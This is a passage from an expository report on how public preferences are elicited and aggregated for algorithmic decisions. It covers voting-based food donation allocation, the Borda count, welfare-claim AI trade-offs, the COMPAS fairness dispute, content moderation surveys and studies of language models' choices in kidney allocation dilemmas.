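The method also affected what people cared about. One member of the charity's staff thought about daily operations and focused on travel time when she compared pairs, but gave priority to income and poverty when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. Neither version is obviously her true preference, but she at least saw both before choosing.

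### Dividing the votes

All but one participant thought that a group's voting power should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the shares that participants proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its models.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
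| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One staff member therefore had about as much influence as five recipient organisations. Participants gave the staff the most votes because they know the whole operation. But the charity wanted the program partly to correct uneven results from its staff's decisions. One volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food was troubled to find that the staff's models gave these little weight. She still called the program fair but trusted the charity less.

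For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the program combines the rankings with the Borda count. An option gets no points for ranking last, one for ranking second to last, and so on. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two voters rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with seven points, against six for A and two for C.

| | A | B | C |
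|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three voters | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two voters | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

A majority puts A first, but B wins by 7 points to 6. B is a good compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second and two people rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If C closed down, A would beat B by 3 to 2. The three voters who favor A could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would give A 6 points, C 5 and B 4.

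Lee and colleagues think such manipulation is virtually impossible in their system, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. This seems right for any single donation. But a pantry's size and the poverty rate around it hardly change from one donation to the next, so its manager could gain by exaggerating how much those features matter. With 3 votes out of 100, the manager would probably gain little.

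### Why errors do less damage to a Borda count

Learned models sometimes mispredict people's preferences, so the voting rule that combines them has to tolerate errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors, meaning it is likely to give the same result with the predicted preferences as with the real ones. They also proved that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities is not robust.

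A larger version of the example suggests why. Suppose 3,000 people rank the options A, B, C and 2,000 rank them B, C, A. Each person's model reverses neighbouring options 25 percent of the time, but options two places apart only 10 percent of the time, because a wide gap is harder to miss. The people themselves prefer A to B by 3,000 to 2,000. Among their models, A gets 75 percent of the first group's votes and 10 percent of the second's, or 2,450 in total, so B wins with 2,550.

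B wins the Borda count either way, by 7,000 points to 6,000 with the real preferences and by 6,300 to 5,650 with the models. The models often get the order wrong for A's supporters, who rank it just above B, but seldom for B's supporters, who rank it far above A. The Borda count already gives more weight to wider gaps, so these errors don't change the winner. The weighting wouldn't help if most of the models erred in the same direction, for instance because the survey made everyone think about travel time.

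### A fairer distribution, on paper

Lee and colleagues ran the program on 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' decisions.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
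| Inequality (0 is equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas that received food | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, yet the drives were slightly shorter. The dispatchers' choices had apparently left room to improve on need and distance at once.

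The voting may not be the reason the program did better than the dispatchers. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent donations, and any program that kept track of past donations could avoid this. The researchers compared their program with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a simple formula written by the staff. The simulation also included only some practical constraints, such as opening hours.

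A dispatcher using the program would see its top twelve organisations, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and make the final choice. Participants liked having a person in charge, who might know, for example, that one organisation bakes peach pies. By 2019 the researchers had connected the program to the charity's software, and their next step was to use it for daily decisions.

### How averaging can shortchange a minority

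The average model in Noothigattu and colleagues' system gives every person equal weight, but this doesn't give every group its share of the decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simple case of two groups with full agreement within each.

Suppose 70 percent of people care only about need and 30 percent care only about distance. Averaging their models gives weights of 0.7 for need and 0.3 for distance. The two groups disagree whenever one organisation is needier and the other is nearer. In these disputes, the averaged model picks the nearer organisation only if its advantage in distance is more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the other's advantage in need. If the differences between organisations are spread evenly in all directions, this happens in 26 percent of disputes, slightly less than the minority's 30 percent share of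 the population.

The gap grows as the groups' priorities move apart. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the minority's share of disputes is

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

For a minority of 30 percent, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | How often they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
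| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A minority with unusual views therefore loses most of its disputes, and it also has the most disputes. Averaging is still better for the minority than a majority vote on each dispute, which it would always lose.

Strategic answers make things worse. Feffer and colleagues assume that groups can report any weights whose squares add up to 1. In the food example, the majority could pretend to prefer distant organisations, reporting 0.90 for need and −0.43 for distance. The average weight on distance becomes 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, so the program ignores distance and the majority wins every dispute. They prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to try it, but people whose livelihoods depended on a program might. *Classes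 of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) adds that such a system should not reward people for voting several times, which is hard to prevent on a public website.

One possible remedy is to use the median of each weight instead of the average. An individual then can't gain by lying, but in the two-group case the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another remedy is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences, which gives nobody a reason to lie. If the program draws a new person each time, much as Freedman's kidney program draws new weights, a 30 percent minority wins 30 percent of disputes. But if a carmaker drew one person for all its cars, the minority would have a 30 percent chance of deciding everything. Feffer and colleagues note the objection that random selection leaves too much to chance when the stakes are high.

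*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* instead studies fairness across a series of decisions. Under a proportional rule, the group that cares about distance would decide about three of every ten disputed donations. In a test on contested Moral Machine dilemmas, a combined model performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it favoured majority opinions. Proportionality suits food donations because they are frequent and each one is small. It is harder to justify in car crashes, because a victim gains nothing from another group having had its turn.

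Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and they recommend discussion alongside voting. Something similar happened at the charity when participants saw one another's models. A staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared a lot about travel time found that many didn't.

### How much people care

A ranking shows which option a person prefers but not how much they would benefit from it. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer one pantry and 49 badly need the food to go to another. A simple vote picks the first. Researchers have recently measured how much benefit a voting rule can lose in this way using its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's.

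*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the distortion of the Borda count is at most

$$\beta \, \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the option that benefits them more. If benefits run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 5, a person choosing between the two extremes picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. The limit is then about 5.07, so with a very large number of voters the Borda winner provides at least 19.7 percent of the greatest possible benefit. That is a weak guarantee, but an earlier limit grew with the square of $\beta$, and other work shows that the new one can't be improved much when $\beta$ is large. The same limit holds for the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Kahng and colleagues' result on errors still favours Borda.

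Other work concerns how many people to ask and how many questions to ask each. An option's Borda score can be estimated from pairwise choices as the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on the error when the people are a random sample. With five options shown equally often, this limit falls until each person has made 25 comparisons, and after that only adding people lowers it. The 23 participants at 412 Food Rescue were not a random sample. Extra questions helped them refine their own models, but no number of extra questions could have supplied the views of the people who eat the food.

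## Welfare claims, bail and online speech: trading off errors and principles

Participants at 412 Food Rescue could weigh a longer drive against a poorer neighbourhood because both can be expressed as numbers. Kidney studies likewise count years of life and dependents. Privacy, fairness and free speech have no natural unit, so nobody can say how much free speech a given amount of public health is worth. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) call such values incommensurate and add that the harm from neglecting either value is also hard to measure.

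Researchers can still ask people which of two principles matters more to them, but some experiments on accuracy and explanation show that the answers are hard to interpret.

### Accuracy or an explanation

Some AI systems are easy to explain, such as one that predicts a patient's health from age, weight and a few other facts. Others combine hundreds of variables in ways that even their engineers can't follow, and these are sometimes more accurate. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how much the public cares about explanations, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain.

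In the first study, 170 Americans rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable in 20 uses, even if it was accurate. Most gave the top rating of 5 for reviewing parole, while the median for organising photos was 2. Later studies found that explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines during a shortage.

In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. A hospital that relied on the earlier ratings might do the opposite, giving up some accuracy for an explanation when lives are at stake. High stakes apparently make people care more about both principles,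 so rating one principle on its own can't show which should take priority.

In both studies, the average answer leaned only mildly towards accuracy, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it more attractive. And because the slider had no units, the answers can't be used to work out how many extra mistakes people would accept in exchange for an explanation.

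*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* instead used citizens' juries, groups of laypeople who discuss a question before answering it. It concludes that people may value explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere. The jurors wanted explanations because they help people improve their future prospects and help humans find and correct a system's biases. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, while a patient mostly needs an accurate diagnosis.

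If people value a principle largely for its effects, researchers can ask about the effects instead, and some of those do come in numbers.

### Weeks saved and claims wrongly rejected

Welfare agencies use AI mainly to decide claims faster. In a report for 2019–2020, the Australian government boasted of processing 1.3 million claims for JobSeeker, an unemployment benefit, in 55 days, when that would normally have taken two and a half years. But welfare AI often focuses on detecting fraud, and it can wrongly reject people who are entitled to help.

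*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) measured how many more wrongful rejections people would tolerate for a faster decision on a welfare claim. In the first two studies, participants compared a public servant with an AI that was some weeks faster but wrongly rejected more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, a conjoint experiment like the Moral Machine, participants chose between two AI programs.

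| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Range of time saved | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% |
| Range of extra wrongful rejections | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |
| Exchange rate | 2.4 points per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% of the wait saved |

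The exchange rate is the increase in wrongful rejections, in percentage points, that cancels out the appeal of the time saved. British participants look twice as tolerant of errors as the Americans in the first study, but their normal wait was half as long. Halving the wait was worth 4 × 2.4 = 9.6 points in the first study, 2 × 5 = 10 in the second and 50 × 0.2 = 10 in the third. People may have considered the share of the wait the AI would save rather than the number of weeks.

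An exchange rate doesn't show whether people want the AI at all. When the AI in the British study was as fast and accurate as public servants, its average rating was 45.4, so people still slightly preferred a human. The percentages can also be read in two ways. If public servants wrongly reject 30 percent of claims, a "50% higher chance" could mean 80 percent (adding 50 points) or 45 percent (adding half of 30). Exchange rates are therefore safer for comparing groups of people than for setting a limit on a real system's errors.

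### Can other people speak for claimants?

Claimants were less willing than everyone else to let an AI decide. Their ratings were 5.9 points lower on average in the first American study and 5.7 points lower in the British one. The largest gap, about 13 points, came when the AI saved little time and added few errors.

In the third study, claimants gave errors slightly less weight than non-claimants did, even though they would be the ones to suffer them. They gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants did. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. The study couldn't detect a general dislike of AI, because every option was an AI.

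A survey of the whole public would largely miss the claimants' view. If a fifth of people are claimants and their average rating is 5.9 points lower than everyone else's, the public average is 4.7 points above the claimants' and only 1.2 below everyone else's. A government that relied on the public average would mostly be following the views of people whose claims the AI will never handle.

Imagining a claimant's view helped non-claimants little or not at all. Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as a member of the other group would. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. Their own answers were 5.9 points higher than claimants', so the exercise brought them no closer. British non-claimants, who earned a few pence for each accurate guess, overestimated by 4.2 points, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between the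 two groups' own answers. Knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits in the past and expecting to claim in the future made no detectable difference.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British study supports this well, since claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The American evidence is weaker. Claimants in the first study underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, and those in the third badly underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants. But all three studies support the view that even well-meaning outsiders are a poor substitute for claimants. This casts some doubt on the arrangement at 412 Food Rescue, where employees of food pantries and shelters represented the people who eat the food. Those employees, though, know their clients far better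 than a random member of the public does.

A government could give claimants' answers extra weight, much as the charity gave its staff extra votes. But it can't assume which way this would shift the result, because vulnerable groups are not always the most suspicious of machines. Bonnefon and colleagues describe growing evidence that people who expect biased treatment from human officials may be the least opposed to letting a machine decide.

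Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no detectable effect on their preferences, even though they believed it. The less they liked a version of the AI, the more they expected its use to reduce their trust in the government. Claimants can't take their claims to another government, but Dong and colleagues warn that some may stop applying for fear of being falsely accused of fraud. This ethical opt-out would leave them without the benefits. Governments can also back down. The German science news service idw describes a city that suspended its welfare AI after criticism from advocacy groups, lawyers and researchers.

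### The COMPAS dispute

The welfare studies treated all wrongful rejections alike, but it also matters whom a machine's mistakes affect. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, the scores mainly help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the program was biased against Black defendants.

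*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains how ProPublica reached this conclusion. ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with police and court records for the following two years, and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
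| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to be flagged as higher risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, emphasised the third row, since flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their race. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, concluded that the investigation relied on faulty statistics and had not shown the program to be biased.

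Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were demanding things that no such program could deliver together. Her proof connects four quantities:

- The base rate, $p$, is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The predictive value, $v$, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The detection rate, $d$, is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags.
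- The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

The first three determine the fourth:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d$$

Suppose a program has a predictive value and a detection rate of 60 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffends, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
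|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone the program flags, if 60% of flags are right | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags. If 60 percent of flags are correct in both groups, group A also gets more wrong flags, and these fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend.

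Engineers could try to lower group A's false positive rate to 10 percent without changing the detection rate. The program would then flag 300 people in group A correctly and 50 wrongly, so 86 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 60 percent in group B. A judge who treated every flagged defendant alike would be too harsh on group B relative to its risk. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program's flags are never wrong. Neither was true of COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

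Those base rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing error that had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The way reoffending is measured is harder to correct. It means a new arrest here, so a group's base rate depends partly on whom the police arrest. If they arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between the base rates comes from bias.

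### Which kind of fairness people prefer

The proof doesn't show which kind of fairness to give up. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so it makes sense to ask people. Bonnefon and colleagues review experiments that have done so and find that the answers depend on the decision:

| Decision | What people preferred, according to the review |
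|---|---|
| Bail | Equal false positive rates across groups, rather than equal accuracy |
| Loans | Priority for the applicants most likely to repay |
| University admissions | Equal admission rates across groups |

The admissions result is doubtful, because the 2019 experiment the review cites for it seems to have been about predicting crime and skin cancer, not admissions. The bail result supports ProPublica's concern about false positives, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Northpointe, because people chose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy (the share of all predictions that are right), while Northpointe defended equal predictive value.

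The answers may differ partly because the same mistake does different kinds of harm. A false positive in a bail hearing can keep somebody in jail who would have caused no trouble. A lender that approves the wrong applicant loses money, but the borrower may also end up with a debt they can't pay, which makes it more reasonable to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. Chouldechova considers equal rates well suited to jobs and university places, where a law may require them, but hard to justify when predicting crime. Even the same risk score can call for different standards depending on how it is used. Some courts use scores to decide who gets extra support after a conviction, where a false positive gives help to somebody who didn't need it.

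The experiments also used different methods, which may explain some of the variation in results. Bonnefon and colleagues would like to see systematic research that separates the effects of method from the effects of the type of decision, such as bail or loans.

People's answers may also depend on how accurate they imagine these programs to be. The review describes a representative German survey in which people thought human experts were wrong 20 to 30 percent of the time when predicting reoffending or unpaid loans, and wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 percent of the time. COMPAS was wrong about 35 percent of the time in ProPublica's data. The conflict between the two kinds of fairness is much milder in a more accurate program. If 90 percent of the flags in the example were right, the false positive rates would be 6.7 and 1.7 percent instead of 40 and 10. Someone who imagines a program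 like that may see little difference between the options, and may answer differently after seeing the real numbers. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend interactive simulations that let people try out an algorithm and see whom it affects.

### When to remove a false post

Free speech has no formula like the false positive rate, so Kozyreva and colleagues asked people to decide concrete cases. They surveyed 2,564 Americans between October and December 2021, with quotas to match the population. Each person judged 16 cases in which somebody had posted false or misleading claims, four each about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change. For each case, respondents decided whether to remove the posts and whether to do nothing further, issue a warning, or suspend the account temporarily or indefinitely.

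The cases varied at random in who owned the account, the owner's political party and number of followers, whether the posts were misleading or completely false, whether this was a first offence, and how much harm followed. Together with the four topics, these factors made 1,728 possible cases. The table gives the largest effects in percentage points.

| Change in the case | Effect on removing the posts | Effect on suspending the account |
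|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial instead of climate change denial | +13 | +16 |
| Severe harm instead of none | +9 | +19 |
| Repeated offence instead of a first one | +4 | +17 |

The account's owner, party and number of followers made little difference overall, and neither did whether a post was misleading or completely false. People seem to have treated suspension as a punishment, which depends on a person's record, and removal more as a judgment about the post itself.

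People chose removal most of the time on every topic, from 58 percent for climate change denial to 71 percent for Holocaust denial. Yet before judging any cases, 47 percent had said that protecting free expression mattered more to them than preventing disinformation. From that answer alone, one would have expected an almost even split. The principle still affected their decisions, since those who put free expression first removed fewer posts, but they made exceptions, most clearly for Holocaust denial.

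The experiment doesn't give an exchange rate between speech and harm, because the harms weren't on a common scale. Severe harm meant five deaths and 150 detentions in the cases about elections, but one death and two injuries in those about the Holocaust. The experiment also stated the harm as a fact, whereas a moderator usually has to act without knowing what a post will cause. The Moral Machine had the same drawback, because it presented deaths as certain. Participants could only remove a post or leave it up, although Kozyreva and colleagues suggest trying milder measures first, such as warning labels.

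### Facts, values and party

Few Democrats left the false posts up. Republicans split almost evenly on three of the topics, and most of them left climate change denial up. Neither party treated the other side's accounts more harshly than its own, so the difference doesn't look like simple partisanship.

The gap between the parties remained when Kozyreva and colleagues looked only at people with accurate beliefs about the topic, which suggests that it didn't come only from disagreement about which posts were false. Democrats and Republicans did disagree about facts. For example, 84 percent of Democrats rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Donald Trump, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. Another American experiment, *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, also found that Republicans were more reluctant to remove misinformation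 even when they agreed that it was inaccurate. A program that learned only from people's decisions couldn't distinguish a disagreement about facts from one about values, even though the first might call for better information and the second for a compromise.

Later studies have mostly examined hate speech, so they extend the 2021 experiment rather than repeat it. *Illusory interparty disagreement* used a similar design with 3,357 Americans in December 2023. It found that Democrats and Republicans agreed on what hate speech to censor but did not know it. Like the non-claimants in the welfare studies, they misjudged what another group wanted. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* found that the type and severity of the speech affected which penalties people chose, which fits the importance of harm in the 2021 experiment.

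Americans' views on content moderation may not represent those of people in other countries. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling a group "filthy animals" who should be punished. Overall, 72 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. In the United States 56 percent did, the lowest share of any country, compared with 82 percent in France. Another 21 percent of all participants chose a warning label or reduced visibility, so some people who voted for removal in 2021 might have preferred a milder option if offered one.

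Right-wing participants were less likely to want removal or suspension in most countries, but not in Slovakia or South Africa. How people ranked free speech against protection from harm predicted their answers in every country. In Slovakia, those near the protective end of the scale were 11 percentage points more likely to want removal or suspension than those near the free-speech end. In Sweden and the United States, the difference was 30 points.

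Most of the largest platforms are American, and Theocharis and colleagues warn that rules based on American values may leave users elsewhere feeling unprotected. Their survey can't show how a platform should treat less obvious cases, because they deliberately used an extreme post, modelled on an example of a violation in the rules of the platform X, and left out the irony and context that make many real posts hard to judge.

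## Language models as judges: who gets the kidney?

Researchers had to supply the priorities for the kidney exchange and food donation programs, but a language model already has some after training. Its developers train it to predict the next words in an enormous amount of text, then to produce answers that people rate highly. It will then choose between two kidney patients on request, although nobody has told it how to weigh age against drinking. Researchers therefore have to find out what a model's priorities are before they can correct them, and they mostly do this by giving it surveys that psychologists wrote for people.

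Dickerson, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce did this in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented at a conference in June 2026. They don't suggest that a chatbot should allocate organs, but hospitals already use language models to help with diagnosis and treatment planning, where the models' moral leanings could influence the advice.

### Nine models take three kidney surveys

Dickerson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since appeared.

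The human answers came from three earlier studies. McElfresh and colleagues' study supplied 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinks per day and number of dependents. The patients differed in one feature in nine pairs and in two or more in the other five. Each model judged every pair 60 times.

When only age or drinking differed, the models nearly always agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less often on dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. Given two 32-year-old non-drinkers, it chose the patient with one dependent over the patient with two in 92 percent of its answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose a patient with two dependents over a patient with none, but split almost evenly when the choice was between two dependents and one. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models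 favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with most people when age or drinking differed too.

Freedman and colleagues' survey shows more clearly how the models combine features. In the survey, 289 people compared eight patients, and each model compared the same patients 30 times. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each patient won.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
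|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Light | No | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | Light | In remission | 77 | 83 | 74 | 81 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63 | 60 | 57 | 72 |
| 70 | Light | No | 56 | 58 | 72 | 47 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 44 | 42 | 29 | 53 |
| 70 | Light | In remission | 36 | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 24 | 16 | 22 | 16 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. For the patients in between, people put age before drinking, while GPT-4o and four other models did the reverse. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the full human ranking.

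DeepSeek-R1 came close to following a strict rule that decides by age first, by drinking if the ages match, and by cancer only if both match. Following this rule exactly would produce win rates of 100, 86, 71, 57, 43, 29, 14 and 0 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's were all within about 5 points of these. People instead weighed the features against each other. They generally favoured the young, but a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer did better than a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer.

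The third set of questions came from Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better on every feature, the models chose the same patient as nearly all the people did. When the features conflicted and people disagreed, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. These models put more weight on years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less on waiting time and obesity.

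The models also varied their answers much less than people did. Across the 14 questions, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the human majority. For the eight models with published figures, between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of answers went against the model's own usual choice. This compares one model answering 60 times with a group of people, and one person would also vary less than a group. Dickerson and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because users would put their questions to a single model repeatedly, so its spread of answers is the one that matters. This is a good argument for a system that decides thousands of cases, because a view held by a small majority would then win nearly all of them.

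### When a model can leave it to chance

People who could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient did so about 30 percent of the time, while the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin most, but still far less than people. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little for most models.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that might have contributed to the kidney disease, and the other did not. In the earlier human study, 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, and most of the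 rest left the decision to chance. Most models left it to chance nearly every time. Models using extended reasoning picked the patient without the habit in only 9.4 percent of their answers, compared with 24.7 percent for models not using it.

In a related set of scenarios, the models held patients about as responsible for their habits as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models gave a rating of 5.6 out of 7 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide who gets a kidney on this basis, while people gave it 3.9.

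Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the scenario explains why these models chose at random when the earlier ones wouldn't flip a coin. Wording doesn't explain it, since they also tried "flip a coin" and got the same result. In their scenario, the two patients were otherwise identical and the habit made no medical difference. In the earlier surveys, heavy drinking could have been a sign that the new kidney would fail sooner. A model that treated drinking purely as a medical warning would count it heavily in those surveys and ignore it in this scenario. That would fit both results, but the studies also used different models.

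Models without extended reasoning also differed from people in a way that is easier to defend. They chose the patient without the habit 37.4 percent of the time if the other patient had known the risks, but only 12.6 percent if the other patient could not easily have found out about them. People's answers barely depended on what the patient could have known.

### What 3,960 human answers could repair

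Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models' choices more like people's by fine-tuning four models on the choices of 132 people. Each person had judged 40 pairs of patients. The models trained on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, then predicted the last 10. The table shows the percentage they got right and the result for a decision tree, a simple program that uses a few yes-or-no questions about the patients.

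| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot. The models moved towards people's preferences on drinking and dependents, and began choosing to flip a coin. However, the best model only did about as well as the decision tree, so what the models had learned from other text gave them no clear advantage. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models were given descriptions of the patients but not of the person choosing, so they couldn't predict both answers when two people disagreed on the same pair.

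More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips also came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to flip a coin in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person did. This may be little better than chance. If people flip a coin 30 percent of the time, a model that flips at random will be wrong on roughly 70 percent of its flips.

Showing a model one person's past choices worked even less well. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight models 20 of one person's choices as examples and had them predict that person's other 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58 to 64. A decision tree trained on the same 20 choices reached 77 percent and a small neural network 82, so the examples contained enough information for more accurate predictions. For a system like the one at 412 Food Rescue, which needs a model of each participant,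 these simple programs would be a better choice than a chatbot with a list of examples.

### Everyday conflicts and unavoidable crashes

Few users will ask a chatbot who should get a kidney, but many ask about family and friends. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters say whether they were in the wrong. In one dilemma, a person had declined to pay for a brother's graduate degree. The researchers had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared how often the models and the people judged the behaviour acceptable.

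The best single models, all from OpenAI, differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. Agreement was close on dilemmas where at least 90 percent of people gave the same verdict. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap for OpenAI's models grew to about 34 points.

Some of this pattern is arithmetic. If a model always gives the majority's verdict, it is off by 5 points when 95 percent of people share that verdict and by 45 points when only 55 percent do. A larger gap on divisive dilemmas therefore shows only that a model took a side too consistently, not that it took the wrong side. The kidney results are stronger evidence of disagreement because the models often chose the less popular patient.

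The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. Russo and colleagues reduced the gap without retraining the models. They worked out how often people invoke each value on a given topic. Each time, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and instructed the model to reason with them, which improved the match with people by 64.3 percent.

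For self-driving cars, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 versions of language models and up to 10,000 dilemmas for each. It treats the nine effects from the Moral Machine as coordinates and measures how far each model is from the human average. The distance $D$ shrinks slowly as the model's size $S$ grows:

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

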